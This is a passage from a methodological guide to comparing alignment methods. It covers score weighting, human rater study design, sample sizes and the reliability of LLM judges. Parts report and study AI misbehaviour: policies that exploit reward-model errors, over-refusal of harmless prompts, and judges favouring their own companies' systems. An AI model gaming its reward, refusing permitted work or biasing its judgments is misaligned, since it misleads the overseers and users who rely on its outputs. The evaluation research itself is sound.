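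Learned weights also reflect what raters reward, which may not be what they should reward. If raters favour long answers, long answers will score higher. Raters who read one response at a time, even when giving an overall preference, cannot judge how many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous answer, because that depends on the whole service and on people outside it whom a dangerous answer might harm. The developer should set the weight for this trade-off openly, with advice from people who understand the harm and from users who would face the refusals, and use raters' judgements for qualities they can see in a response.

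### The case for a single score

The best argument for a single score is that someone has to make a decision. A developer who looks at the two error rates and releases the DPO model has acted as if the weight w were above 0.24, even if nobody wrote that number down. If the developer publishes a weight, critics can dispute it and calculate how a different weight would change the result, which they can't do if the developer just made a judgement from a table.

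A score fixed in advance also limits researchers' freedom to emphasise whichever measure favours their method. It is useful during training too, because researchers searching over hundreds of settings need an automatic rule for choosing the best run.

The main risk of a combined score is that developers will train for it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses one form of this, in which developers deliberately train on a benchmark's datasets to raise their model's combined ranking. Keeping some test prompts private helps prevent this. Publishing the score on each measure beside the total also helps, because readers can then see when a model gained most of its total from one measure.

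A single score is most convincing when researchers set its scales and weights before seeing the results, and the same method wins under every weighting the intended users would consider reasonable. If the winner changes within that range, the researchers should report the weight at which it changes and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the service.

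## How should human raters compare several methods?

Before collecting human judgments, researchers have to decide who the raters are, what they will read and what question they will answer. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model of that name, describes a fairly typical procedure. For each comparison with a rival model, about 65 people judged pairs of responses to about 800 prompts. Cohere was mostly comparing finished products, but the same design would work for several policies trained from one reference model.

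### Which raters and which prompts?

Raters should resemble the people whose preferences the study is about. A developer who wants to know which method produces the better programming assistant needs programmers, and one who serves several countries needs raters from each. In practice, researchers often recruit whoever is easy to reach, and the resulting win rates reflect only that group's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, hired native English speakers in the United States through a website for small paid tasks, and acknowledged that other users may have different preferences.

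Cohere asked its raters to write the prompts from scratch, which made rival models less likely to have already trained on them. It wanted complex prompts, and measured complexity by counting the separate things a prompt asks for, so a request for a summary of a certain length counts as two. An older Cohere model helped filter the prompts, leaving 350 general ones, 150 that needed reasoning and 300 about code. Cohere preferred this to an open site like Chatbot Arena because a new model there can need thousands of votes for a reliable score, and visitors' prompts tend to be about simple topics.

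The mix of prompts determines how much each kind of task counts in the overall result. Against DeepSeek V3, Command A won 49.0% of the general comparisons and 54.7% of the code comparisons. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%, but if both were the true win rates, a developer could make either model the overall winner by changing the share of code prompts.

Researchers can also choose prompts that are likely to show a difference between the models. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' responses differed, using the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. On the top 20% of prompts, raters declared up to 54% fewer ties than on a random sample. Choosing prompts this way saves money, but the win rate then describes only the prompts where the two models differ most. With five methods, each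 of the ten pairs would get its own selection of prompts, so the win rates would not be comparable across pairs.

### One question or several?

A rater can say which response is better overall, or judge accuracy, clarity and safety separately. The overall question leaves each rater to decide how much each quality matters. Separate questions show why a method won, but someone then has to combine the answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend asking both kinds, so that the overall preference comes from the rater and not from an average of the separate ratings. Cohere's raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5, could label common kinds of failure, and then chose between the responses.

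Raters' overall preferences are a poor test of factual accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, and that raters noticed fewer of these errors when a response sounded assertive. An alignment method that makes a model sound more confident could therefore raise its win rate without making it more accurate.

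Also asking raters about accuracy only partly solves this, because tone affected their error labels as well as their preferences. It is safer to have other people check the claims in each response against a source, and to report the error rate beside the win rate.

### Ratings or choices?

The simplest way to compare five methods is to have raters score every response from 1 to 5 and then average the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to this for several reasons.

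Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much to a rater as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody can check. Even if the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater privately values responses on a scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Every response from method X is worth 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of method Y's responses are worth 3.1 and half are worth 2.1, so they get 4s and 3s. Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3, although its responses are worth only 2.6 on average. This can happen only when the methods are close in quality, which is when researchers most need help telling them apart.

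Raters also use scales differently. If one rater gives scores from 0 to 100 and another only from 90 to 100, the first has about ten times as much influence on the gap between two methods. Showing all raters the best and worst possible answers would help, but a request for a story has no single best answer.

Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids the problems of rating scales, and it suits alignment methods because the differences between them are often small. But a choice doesn't show how much better the winner was. A method could win 60% of its comparisons and still be unusable because of its responses in some of the others.

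Cohere's raters used a five-point scale, on which either response could be much better or slightly better, or the two could tie. Cohere then counted strong and slight preferences alike. It found that using the full scale did not change the ranking of models, and that the extra options made raters more confident in their answers. Researchers comparing alignment methods should still publish how often each one lost by a lot, because methods with the same win rate can differ in how often they fail badly.

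### Asking about the whole system

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose letting raters judge the systems themselves, in a procedure they call system-level probabilistic assessment:

1. Recruit raters from the population of interest. Give each one several prompts, with a response from every system to each prompt.
2. Ask each rater for the percentage chance that system X is better than system Y, given what they have read.
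3. As an optional check, ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.
4. Average the answers across raters and test whether the result differs from 50%.

Each rater decides how much a terrible response should count against an otherwise good system. In a trial with images, raters who saw only one example from each system were surprisingly sure of their answers, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise showing at least four.

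They tested the procedure on stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Ninety raters read five stories from each source. Earlier research suggested five results: each GPT-3 model should beat the next smaller one, and human writers should beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The new procedure reproduced all five, while average ratings reproduced two and put the largest model above the human writers.

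That result overstates the new procedure's advantage. Raters gave their percentages after reading five stories per source but rated only the first story, so the percentages drew on more evidence than the ratings. In addition, one of the five successes was a comparison that found no difference.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that low power can't explain the failure of the ratings, because every test had power close to 100% even at the 0.1% level. That can't be true of the two comparisons of neighbouring GPT-3 models that were not significant at the 10% level. At the 0.1% level, those tests would have had less than 10% power to detect differences of the size observed.

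The main argument for asking raters about whole systems is therefore the one about rare, severe failures. The question also has drawbacks, since each answer requires a lot of reading and the percentage measures how sure raters are that one system is better, not how much better it is. In a study of alignment methods, it would work well as an additional question for raters who have already read several responses from each method.

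### Ties, hidden names and random order

Some studies discourage ties. The instructions for raters in *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, allow a tie only if the rater can't decide, and include separate labels for when both responses are good and when both are bad. These labels are useful because a win rate can't show that both methods failed.

The treatment of ties can also change a ranking. Suppose methods A and B each face the same opponent 100 times.

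| Method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins only | Ties count half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 15 | 45% | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| B | 40 | 25 | 35 | 40% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

A leads if only outright wins count, and B leads under the other two rules. Cohere counts a tie as half a win. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of models that imitate judges' questions in court, reports rankings by both outright wins and a win rate that gives partial credit for ties, so readers can see whether the choice of rule matters.

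Raters should not know which method wrote which response. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of models in Indian languages, three people judged each pair of responses with the model names hidden. Even then, a visible feature such as length can reveal which method wrote a response, or raters may use it as a shortcut for judging quality. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky shortened the human-written stories so that none was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt. Trimming responses from alignment methods would remove a real effect of training, so it is better to leave them unedited and report their lengths.

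The order of responses matters because some raters may favour whichever they read first. If raters choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time, a method that always comes first will appear to win 55% to 45%. Cohere shuffled the order at random for each pair. *PARIKSHA* placed every model first and second equally often, which removes any imbalance that random shuffling leaves. Five methods make ten pairs, and each rater should judge a similar mix of them, or differences between raters can look like differences between methods.

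### Is disagreement noise?

Raters often disagree about the same pair of responses. In Boubdir and colleagues' study, they agreed about 70% of the time.

In their study of machine translation, *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) treat disagreement among raters as noise. On this view, every output has a true quality, each judgment measures it imperfectly, and averaging more judgments gives a more accurate estimate. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, make the same assumption when they describe human judgments as unbiased but highly variable. The assumption is reasonable for translation, where a sentence with the wrong meaning is wrong for every reader.

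Averaging raters' scores is less convincing for conversation. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARC* that people disagree about responses for systematic reasons, so an average can hide a real division. They propose penalising disagreement when choosing responses, which can favour a response most raters find acceptable over one with a slightly higher average that some strongly dislike.

Suppose half the raters are experts, who prefer method A to method B 70% of the time, and half are beginners, who prefer A 40% of the time. A's overall win rate is 55%. Collecting more judgments would only make that estimate more precise, but 55% describes neither group. If three-quarters of the users are beginners and the rest are experts, A's win rate among users is 47.5%, so the developer should choose B or offer both.

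Both explanations can be true in one study, and researchers can test for each. If they show some raters the same pair again later and the answers change, that part of the disagreement is noise. If a method's win rate differs between groups of raters, that difference is worth reporting. With N judgments split evenly between two groups, the gap between the groups' win rates has a standard error of about 1/√N, twice that of the overall win rate. Detecting a 10-point gap with 90% power takes about 1,050 judgments in total. Researchers should name the groups in advance, because if raters can be divided in many ways, a few divisions will show large gaps by chance.

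Merging several raters' answers into one label can easily hide disagreement. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* counts a pair as a tie in its weighted win rate both when raters made opposite choices and when everyone found the pair equal. Boubdir and colleagues averaged the votes of up to ten raters and called the result a tie when it was close enough to even.

Taking a majority vote can raise a method's win rate even though the methods haven't changed. If every rater independently prefers A 60% of the time, the majority of three prefers A 64.8% of the time. Win rates from majority votes are therefore not comparable with those from individual judgments. Publishing every vote lets readers calculate either.

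### How many judgments does one pair need?

In the single-author preprint *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) uses the standard error of a win rate to derive a formula for how many decisive (non-tied) judgments are needed.

Suppose raters make n independent choices between methods A and B. If the methods were equally good, the observed win rate would have a standard error of 1/(2√n). The difference is significant at the 5% level if the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

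Now suppose that A's true win rate is 50% plus the preference margin δ. Observed win rates will centre on this value. For 90% of them to pass the threshold, the centre must be a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.28 standard errors below its mean. The margin therefore has to be:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

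The table applies the formula to several win rates. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction for ten tests, one for each pair of the five methods, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81.

| True win rate | Judgments for one test | Judgments per pair with ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6,570 | 10,450 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 1,670 |
| 56% | 730 | 1,160 |
| 60% | 260 | 420 |
| 70% | 66 | 104 |

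Ties add to these numbers. If 20% of judgments are ties, a study needs about 1,310 judgments to obtain 1,050 decisive ones. With the correct standard error, a test needs about the same total whether it leaves ties out or counts each as half a win. Lee argues that counting ties as half a win increases the requirement further because it shrinks the margin, in this example by turning a 55% win rate into 54%. But ties also reduce the variation between judgments, which offsets the smaller margin.

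By this formula, Cohere's 800 prompts could reliably detect a true win rate of about 56% if there were no ties and each prompt got one judgment. With fewer prompts in each category, the win rate would have to be higher, about 59% for general or code prompts alone and 63% for reasoning. Command A won 50.4% of its general comparisons with GPT-4o. Cohere gives no confidence intervals, but the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 56%. Cohere's description of the two models as competitive is fair, though the data don't show that they are equally good.

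Cohere also used human raters to measure the effect of its final training stage, which alternated between two alignment methods. The raters compared each version of the model, with and without this stage, against GPT-4o.

| Prompts | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% | 1.9 |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% | 1.7 |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% | 4.3 |

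The last column is calculated by treating the two sets of judgments as independent and ignoring ties. On that basis, only the gain on code is clear on its own, but the results for all 800 prompts together leave little doubt that the final stage helped.

### How close are real models?

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive judgments each. In six of them, the better model won no more than 60% of the time, a margin of at most 0.10. Lee writes that such pairs need at least 500 judgments. That holds for the typical pair in the group, whose margin was 0.072, but a pair with a margin of exactly 0.10 needs about 260.

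According to the paper's abstract, most comparisons have small margins, but the median margin across the 34 pairs was 0.32, large enough to detect with 26 judgments. Lee found a higher share of close pairs, 41%, on a similar site for code. But that figure includes pairs with as few as ten decisive judgments, and a win rate from ten judgments has a standard error of 16 points.

Policies trained with different alignment methods are likely to be closer in quality than public chatbots are, because they usually share a reference model and often their training data. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, DPO's best run won 47.5% of its comparisons with SimPO's best run. Human raters would have to make about 4,200 decisive judgments to detect a true margin that small.

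Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the result into the formula. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 gives a planned sample of about 730 judgments. But that pilot result is compatible with any true win rate from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 52%, the study would need nine times as many judgments as planned. It is better to decide how large a difference would change the choice of method and plan the study to detect it. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating how often raters will declare a tie.

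### Can a better choice of prompts reduce the number?

Lee proves that when two methods differ mainly on certain types of prompt, but researchers don't know which, no way of dividing the judgments has a much better worst case than giving each type its normal share. Any plan that neglects a type will do badly if the difference is there.

The alternative is to test every type briefly and use the rest of the budget on those with the largest apparent margins. This can help when a few types account for most of the difference. When Lee tried it by resampling existing judgments from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with defined tasks, average statistical power over 15 pairs of models rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. On Chatbot Arena, it gave no improvement on average.

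The theorem also concerns whether A and B differ on any type of prompt, while most developers ask which is better overall. Lee adds up the squared margins, so types on which A is better and types on which B is better both count as evidence of a difference. If A wins 60% of comparisons on half of the prompts and 40% on the other half, its overall win rate is 50%, and no number of judgments would make it the overall winner. Reporting each type separately would reveal the difference. Researchers who concentrate their judgments on a few types must reweight the results before they quote an overall win rate.

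Lee also argues that a curated set such as MT-Bench makes differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Chatbot Arena (0.321). Lee found 1.5 times as much variation between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. However, nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt had only one judgment per pair of models, so that figure includes noise in individual judgments as well as real differences between prompts.

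### A budget for five methods

Suppose a team wants to compare five methods and considers a 55% win rate the smallest difference worth finding. Comparing every pair takes ten sets of 1,050 decisive judgments, or 10,500 in total. The correction for ten tests raises this to 1,670 per pair, or 16,700 in total. If a fifth of all judgments are ties and each judgment takes five minutes, the raters need about 1,700 hours.

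Comparing five methods with a common baseline, as Cohere did with a fixed competitor, takes only five sets of judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten. But any conclusion about two methods then depends on two uncertain win rates, so each set must be twice as large, and both designs need the same number of judgments. The baseline design needs fewer judgments than comparing all pairs when there are six or more methods, and more when there are four or fewer.

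| Design | Sets | Judgments per set | Total | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, each analysed separately | 10 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 16,700 |
| All pairs, one Bradley–Terry model | 10 | 420 | 4,200 | 6,700 |
| Baseline about as good as the methods | 5 | 2,100 | 10,500 | 16,700 |
| Baseline that loses about 90% of the time | 5 | 6,300 | 31,500 | 50,000 |

The second row lists fewer judgments because a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a single score, also uses indirect evidence. If A beats C more often than B does, that suggests A is better than B. With k methods, this evidence reduces the judgments needed by a factor of k/2, provided that the methods are close and one score per method describes the preferences well. The model can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Researchers who collect judgments on all pairs can look for one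 by checking the model's predictions against each observed win rate, which the baseline design doesn't allow.

The last row shows why the reference model can be a poor baseline. Suppose B beats it 90% of the time and A beats B 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats the baseline 91.7% of the time, so a 5-point margin between the methods shrinks to 1.7 points. Some published results are even more lopsided, such as the 98.3% that DAR scored against its starting model. A strong rival of similar quality makes a better baseline. The design's main advantage is that a team can add a sixth method later by collecting one more set.

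The ten pairs are unlikely to be equally close. If the Bradley–Terry scores are evenly spaced and each method beats the next one 55% of the time, the best beats the worst 69% of the time. With the correction, that pair needs about 115 judgments, while each pair of adjacent methods needs 1,670. A team that knew the order in advance could halve the total to about 8,500.

Nobody knows in advance how the methods rank, but a team can stop early on pairs that turn out to be easy to tell apart. Wei and colleagues studied this with 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, most of which had too few judgments to detect the differences between systems. Their procedure sets in advance when to examine the results, makes each test stricter to allow for repeated testing, and moves the remaining judgments to the pairs that are still close. This saved up to 18% of the judgments at the same statistical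 power. Without stricter tests, a team that checks at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find a difference between two equally good methods about 14% of the time.

### Why 1,000 judgments can be worth far fewer

All these totals assume that judgments are independent. Three raters who read the same two responses will tend to agree, because one response may simply be better. The judgments of one rater also go together, since someone who likes long answers will keep choosing the wordier method. If judgments come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the win rate increases by a factor of:

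1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose three raters judge each of 350 prompts, and the correlation between judgments of the same prompt is 0.3. The variance of the average judgment is then 1.6 times what it would be if all the judgments were independent, so the 1,050 judgments give as much information as about 660 independent ones. One judgment on each of 1,050 prompts would give more information for the same number of ratings.

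Relying on a few raters can greatly reduce the information a study collects. If Cohere's 65 raters shared 800 judgments equally, each made about 12. Assuming, for illustration, a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same rater, the 800 would carry as much information as about 510 independent judgments. If five people had done the same work, that number would fall to about 90. Even with unlimited prompts, it could never exceed 100, because the study would still have sampled only five people's tastes.

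Lee reports that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference to the standard errors on Chatbot Arena. But over 99.9% of the prompts there appeared only once for a given pair of models, so almost none had repeated judgments that could be correlated. The check also grouped judgments by prompt, not by rater, so it is no reason to ignore correlation in a study where three people judge each prompt or a small team does all the rating.

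The all-pairs design also links judgments that share a response. If each of the five methods writes one response to a prompt, each response appears in four pairs, and a bad one can lose all four. The total of 4,200 for the Bradley–Terry analysis is therefore optimistic when all ten pairs share the same prompts. Researchers can account for these links by resampling whole prompts and whole raters, instead of single judgments, when they calculate confidence intervals.

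A sensible compromise is to spread most of the judgments over new prompts and as many suitable raters as the team can recruit, and to have three or more people judge a random tenth of the pairs. From that tenth, the team can estimate how strongly judgments of the same prompt are correlated and correct the sample size before collecting the rest.

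## When can a model replace human raters?

Comparing five methods with human raters could take about 1,700 hours of reading. A language model can judge the same pairs far faster, so most studies of alignment methods use one for at least some of their results. Whether it can replace people depends on the kind of errors it makes. Random errors make two methods look more alike than they are, but researchers can make up for that by collecting more comparisons. Errors that favour one method can put the wrong method first, no matter how many comparisons there are.

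### How random errors shrink a win rate

Suppose method A writes the better response in a share w of comparisons, and the judge picks the better response with probability a, whichever method wrote it. The judge picks A either when A is better and the judge is right, with probability wa, or when B is better and the judge is wrong, with probability (1 − w)(1 − a). Adding the two gives:

observed win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

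A perfect judge leaves the win rate unchanged, and a judge that guesses at random gives 50% whichever method is better. A judge with accuracy between these two moves the win rate closer to 50%, but the better method still wins more often if there are enough comparisons.

Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%, so the factor 2a − 1 is 0.4, and a method that truly wins 60% of the time appears to win 54%. With their 200 prompts, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when the observed win rate is about 9.9 points above 50%. Dividing by 0.4 gives about 25 points, so a method would have to truly win about 75% of the time to reach that power. If it truly won 60%, the test would detect the difference only about 20% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take around 1,200 prompts.

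The formula assumes that one response in each pair is truly better and that the judge is equally accurate whichever method wrote the better one. The power calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent. The published win rates fit these assumptions badly. With a 70% accurate judge, even a method that always wrote the better response should win only 70% of its comparisons, but GRPO won 75% on summarisation. DPO's 69% would imply that its response was truly better in 97.5% of pairs.

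GRPO's extra 5 points are about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain them, but it seems more likely that 70% is the wrong figure for these pairs. The judge may be more accurate when one response is much better than the other, or its errors may favour the trained models.

Accuracy is also hard to measure because human labels contain errors. Two raters who each pick the better response 82% of the time, with independent errors, agree only 70% of the time. A judge that agrees with individual raters 70% of the time may therefore be as accurate as they are.

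### Errors that favour one method

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It works for pairs too. Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when A's response is better and a₂ its accuracy when B's is better:

observed win rate = a₁w + (1 − a₂)(1 − w)

If the model picks A in 80% of the comparisons A should win (a₁) and B in 60% of the comparisons B should win (a₂), two equally good methods appear to split their comparisons 60% to 40%. If A truly wins only 40% of the time, it appears to win 56%. More comparisons would make these estimates look more certain without correcting the error.

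Model judges can favour whichever response comes first, but this bias is the easiest to handle. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that humans had already voted on, showing every judge each pair in both orders. Depending on the judge, the two verdicts matched in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons. Han and Kim counted conflicting verdicts as ties, so a judge's preference for the first response could not favour either system.

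Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 chose the longer response about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Alignment methods produce responses of different lengths, so this bias favours some methods over others. Ahrabian and colleagues' best DPO run averaged 120 tokens per response and their best SimPO run averaged 92, which would give DPO an advantage with such a judge, though probably a small one.

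Style can have the same effect. When human raters in *PARIKSHA* found invented facts in both responses, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. After reading some of these cases, the researchers concluded that confident wording misled GPT-4 more easily than it misled people. Sounding confident may therefore help a method even more with a judge like GPT-4 than with human raters. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of these effects may be different for current judges.

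Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or that of related models. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 ranked an average of 1.4 places higher when it was the judge than when people were, the largest rise among 11 models. Han and Kim found a less consistent pattern. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' systems more than human voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

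Self-preference matters less when every method starts from the same reference model, since all the policies are then equally related to the judge. It can still affect the comparison if a policy is trained on responses that the judge wrote or selected, because that policy may come to write like the judge. Reference answers can also introduce self-preference. Janiak and colleagues had their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, write the reference answers for their unfamiliar harmful prompts, and people then checked and corrected the answers. If the judge prefers its own style, every method's score falls, but it falls less for methods whose refusals resemble Llama's.

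### Should researchers correct for length?

The best-known correction for length bias began with AlpacaEval in 2024. It uses logistic regression to predict the judge's choices from which model wrote the response, how its length differs from the opponent's, and how difficult the prompt is. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length difference set to zero.

Suppose we ignore prompt difficulty, and the log-odds that the judge prefers A are 0.2 + 0.4d, where d is how much longer A's answer is than the one it is compared with, divided by the usual difference. At A's usual length, d is 1, so the log-odds are 0.6 and A wins 65% of the time. Setting d to zero gives log-odds of 0.2 and a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

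Some researchers now check the effect of length without a regression, by comparing only responses of similar length. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much less helpful safety training makes models in different languages. They used harmless prompts that look dangerous, and GPT-5 mini compared each model's responses with those of a version whose refusal behaviour had been removed. For Gemma 3, the loss in helpfulness was 19.3 points larger in other languages than in English. When they kept only pairs whose lengths were within a factor of 1.5 (66% of all pairs), the gap fell to 13.3 points. For Qwen2.5, it fell from 10.9 to 8.0 points.

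Yoon and colleagues attribute part of that fall to longer responses being more informative. The main risk of any length correction is that it discounts real improvements. If a method adds a missing step or a useful example, setting the length difference to zero removes that benefit along with the padding. Length matching can also discard the most important pairs. A refusal is usually much shorter than a helpful answer, so many pairs in which only one model refused will be excluded.

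Correcting a model judge for its preference for length can also move its ratings further from those of the people it is meant to replace. In *PARIKSHA*, human raters favoured longer responses slightly more than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4's preference for length was, if anything, too weak to predict what people would choose. Removing that preference makes sense only if the developer thinks people are wrong to favour length.

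Researchers should therefore report both win rates and the average length of each method's responses. A large gap between the two win rates is a reason to test the effect of length directly, by asking every policy for answers of the same length or by having people mark which parts of the longer answers are useful.

### What if the judge resembles the reward model?

Over-optimisation produces responses that the reward model scores too highly, and a judge with the same weaknesses will overrate them too. The judge's accuracy then depends on which method produced the better response, and the observed win rate rises most for the method that exploited the reward model most.

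Spangher and colleagues' design carries this risk because the reward model and the judge were both Gemma models. Models from one family often share training data and may favor similar responses. This could be one reason GRPO's win rate exceeded the judge's supposed accuracy, though the study doesn't test this.

Research on search engines provides a clearer case. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that judges built on language models placed every search-ranking system that was also built on language models above a set of benchmark rankings that should have beaten them. This shows that a shared preference can reverse a result, but because search ranking differs from conversation, it doesn't show how often that happens with alignment methods.

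A judge from another model family is less likely to share the reward model's errors, but it still may, since different companies may train on similar preference data. A better check is to have people label pairs from the policies with the highest rewards. If the judge prefers the trained policy's outputs much more often than people do, and the gap grows with the policy's KL divergence, the judge probably shares the reward model's errors.

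### How often do judges agree with people?

Janiak and colleagues compared their judge with three expert annotators, who marked whether each response was at least as good as a reference answer. They also compared pairs of model judges drawn from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

| Quality | Agreement with people | Agreement between model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 63.2% | 35% to 65% |
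| Factuality | 77.6% | 61% to 84% |
| Proactivity | 84.8% | – |
| False acceptance | 98.4% | – |
| False refusal | 100% | 45% to 100% |

The judge did best on the most clear-cut questions. People can usually tell whether a response contains dangerous instructions, but they may disagree about whether an explanation is too long. On false refusals, Llama and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, and the low agreement figures all involve GPT-4o mini.

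The annotators labeled responses from Llama 3.1 70B, Command R+, Mistral NeMo and Mixtral 8×7B, not from the LLaMA-7B policies in the study, which are far less capable. One of the four models was also the judge. The agreement figures therefore measure the judge's performance on good responses from finished products, and it may make different errors on weaker ones.

The conciseness scores suggest that the judge's accuracy varied. If the judge were right 63.2% of the time whether or not a response was concise enough, every method's expected score would lie between 36.8% and 63.2%. On AlpacaEval at a temperature of 1.0, DPO scored 25.6%, far below that range. Either the judge was more accurate on these policies or it failed more of the responses that people would have passed. The comparison between model judges doesn't settle this, because it included only DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

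High agreement can also be less impressive than it looks. If a judge and a rater each call 98% of responses safe, they will agree 96% of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, 98.4% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.59.

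Yoon and colleagues report κ as well as raw agreement. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, one per language, each judged about 100 pairs, and their κ with GPT-5 mini was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65 respectively. The speakers and the model gave different verdicts on 67 of the 292 pairs. In 47 of these, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. In the other 20, they picked opposite winners. When both picked a winner, they agreed 90% of the time.

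The researchers describe the 47 cases as agreement about which response was better, but a rater who declares a tie hasn't picked a better one. Each language also had only one annotator, so we can't tell whether a second native speaker would have agreed with the first.

Han and Kim found much lower agreement, with a median κ of 0.22. Part of the difference comes from their design, which excluded human ties but let the judges declare them, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one vote, from an anonymous visitor. Even so, the gap between 0.22 and 0.65 shows why a developer can't assume a judge will be as reliable as it was in another study.

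Whether a model can replace human raters also depends on the statistic used to compare them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Correlation can be high even when scores don't match, so a judge that rates every response one point higher than people do would correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same score.

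### Can a judge agree with people and still rank methods wrongly?

A judge can disagree with people on many pairs of responses and still rank the methods correctly, because random errors tend to cancel out. In *PARIKSHA*, κ between GPT-4 and people was 0.49 for individual pairs of responses, close to the 0.54 among people. Their rankings of the models had an average Kendall's τ of 0.76. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on about 88% of model pairs.

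*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) also found that three model judges ranked three experimental settings in the same order as human annotators did, despite weak agreement on individual scores. But with only three settings, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

Han and Kim registered a prediction that rankings would hold when the judge changed, but the prediction failed. The table compares each judge's ranking of nine chatbots with the human ranking. For the 23 pairs of chatbots that differed significantly in the human votes, the last column shows how many of the judge's significant results favored the same chatbot as the humans.

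| Judge | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Significant results that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The two larger Claude models' judgments were further from the voters' than Haiku's were, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily a better substitute for people. A more capable judge may detect errors that voters missed, but then its judgments measure something other than the voters' preferences.

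Haiku and Flash-Lite also needed less data than people did. For 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 of their verdicts were enough to reproduce the human result reliably, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. A judge with little bias can therefore be more efficient than individual voters. Luna failed to reproduce the human result for 16 pairs even with the largest samples tested.

Adding a second judge from another company was of limited help. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same 22 correct conclusions and made the same mistake. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. A researcher without human labels can't tell which of these situations applies. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Chatbot Arena's team, which found that when twelve judges all chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the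 time, though some of those disagreements must reflect the tastes or mistakes of a single voter.

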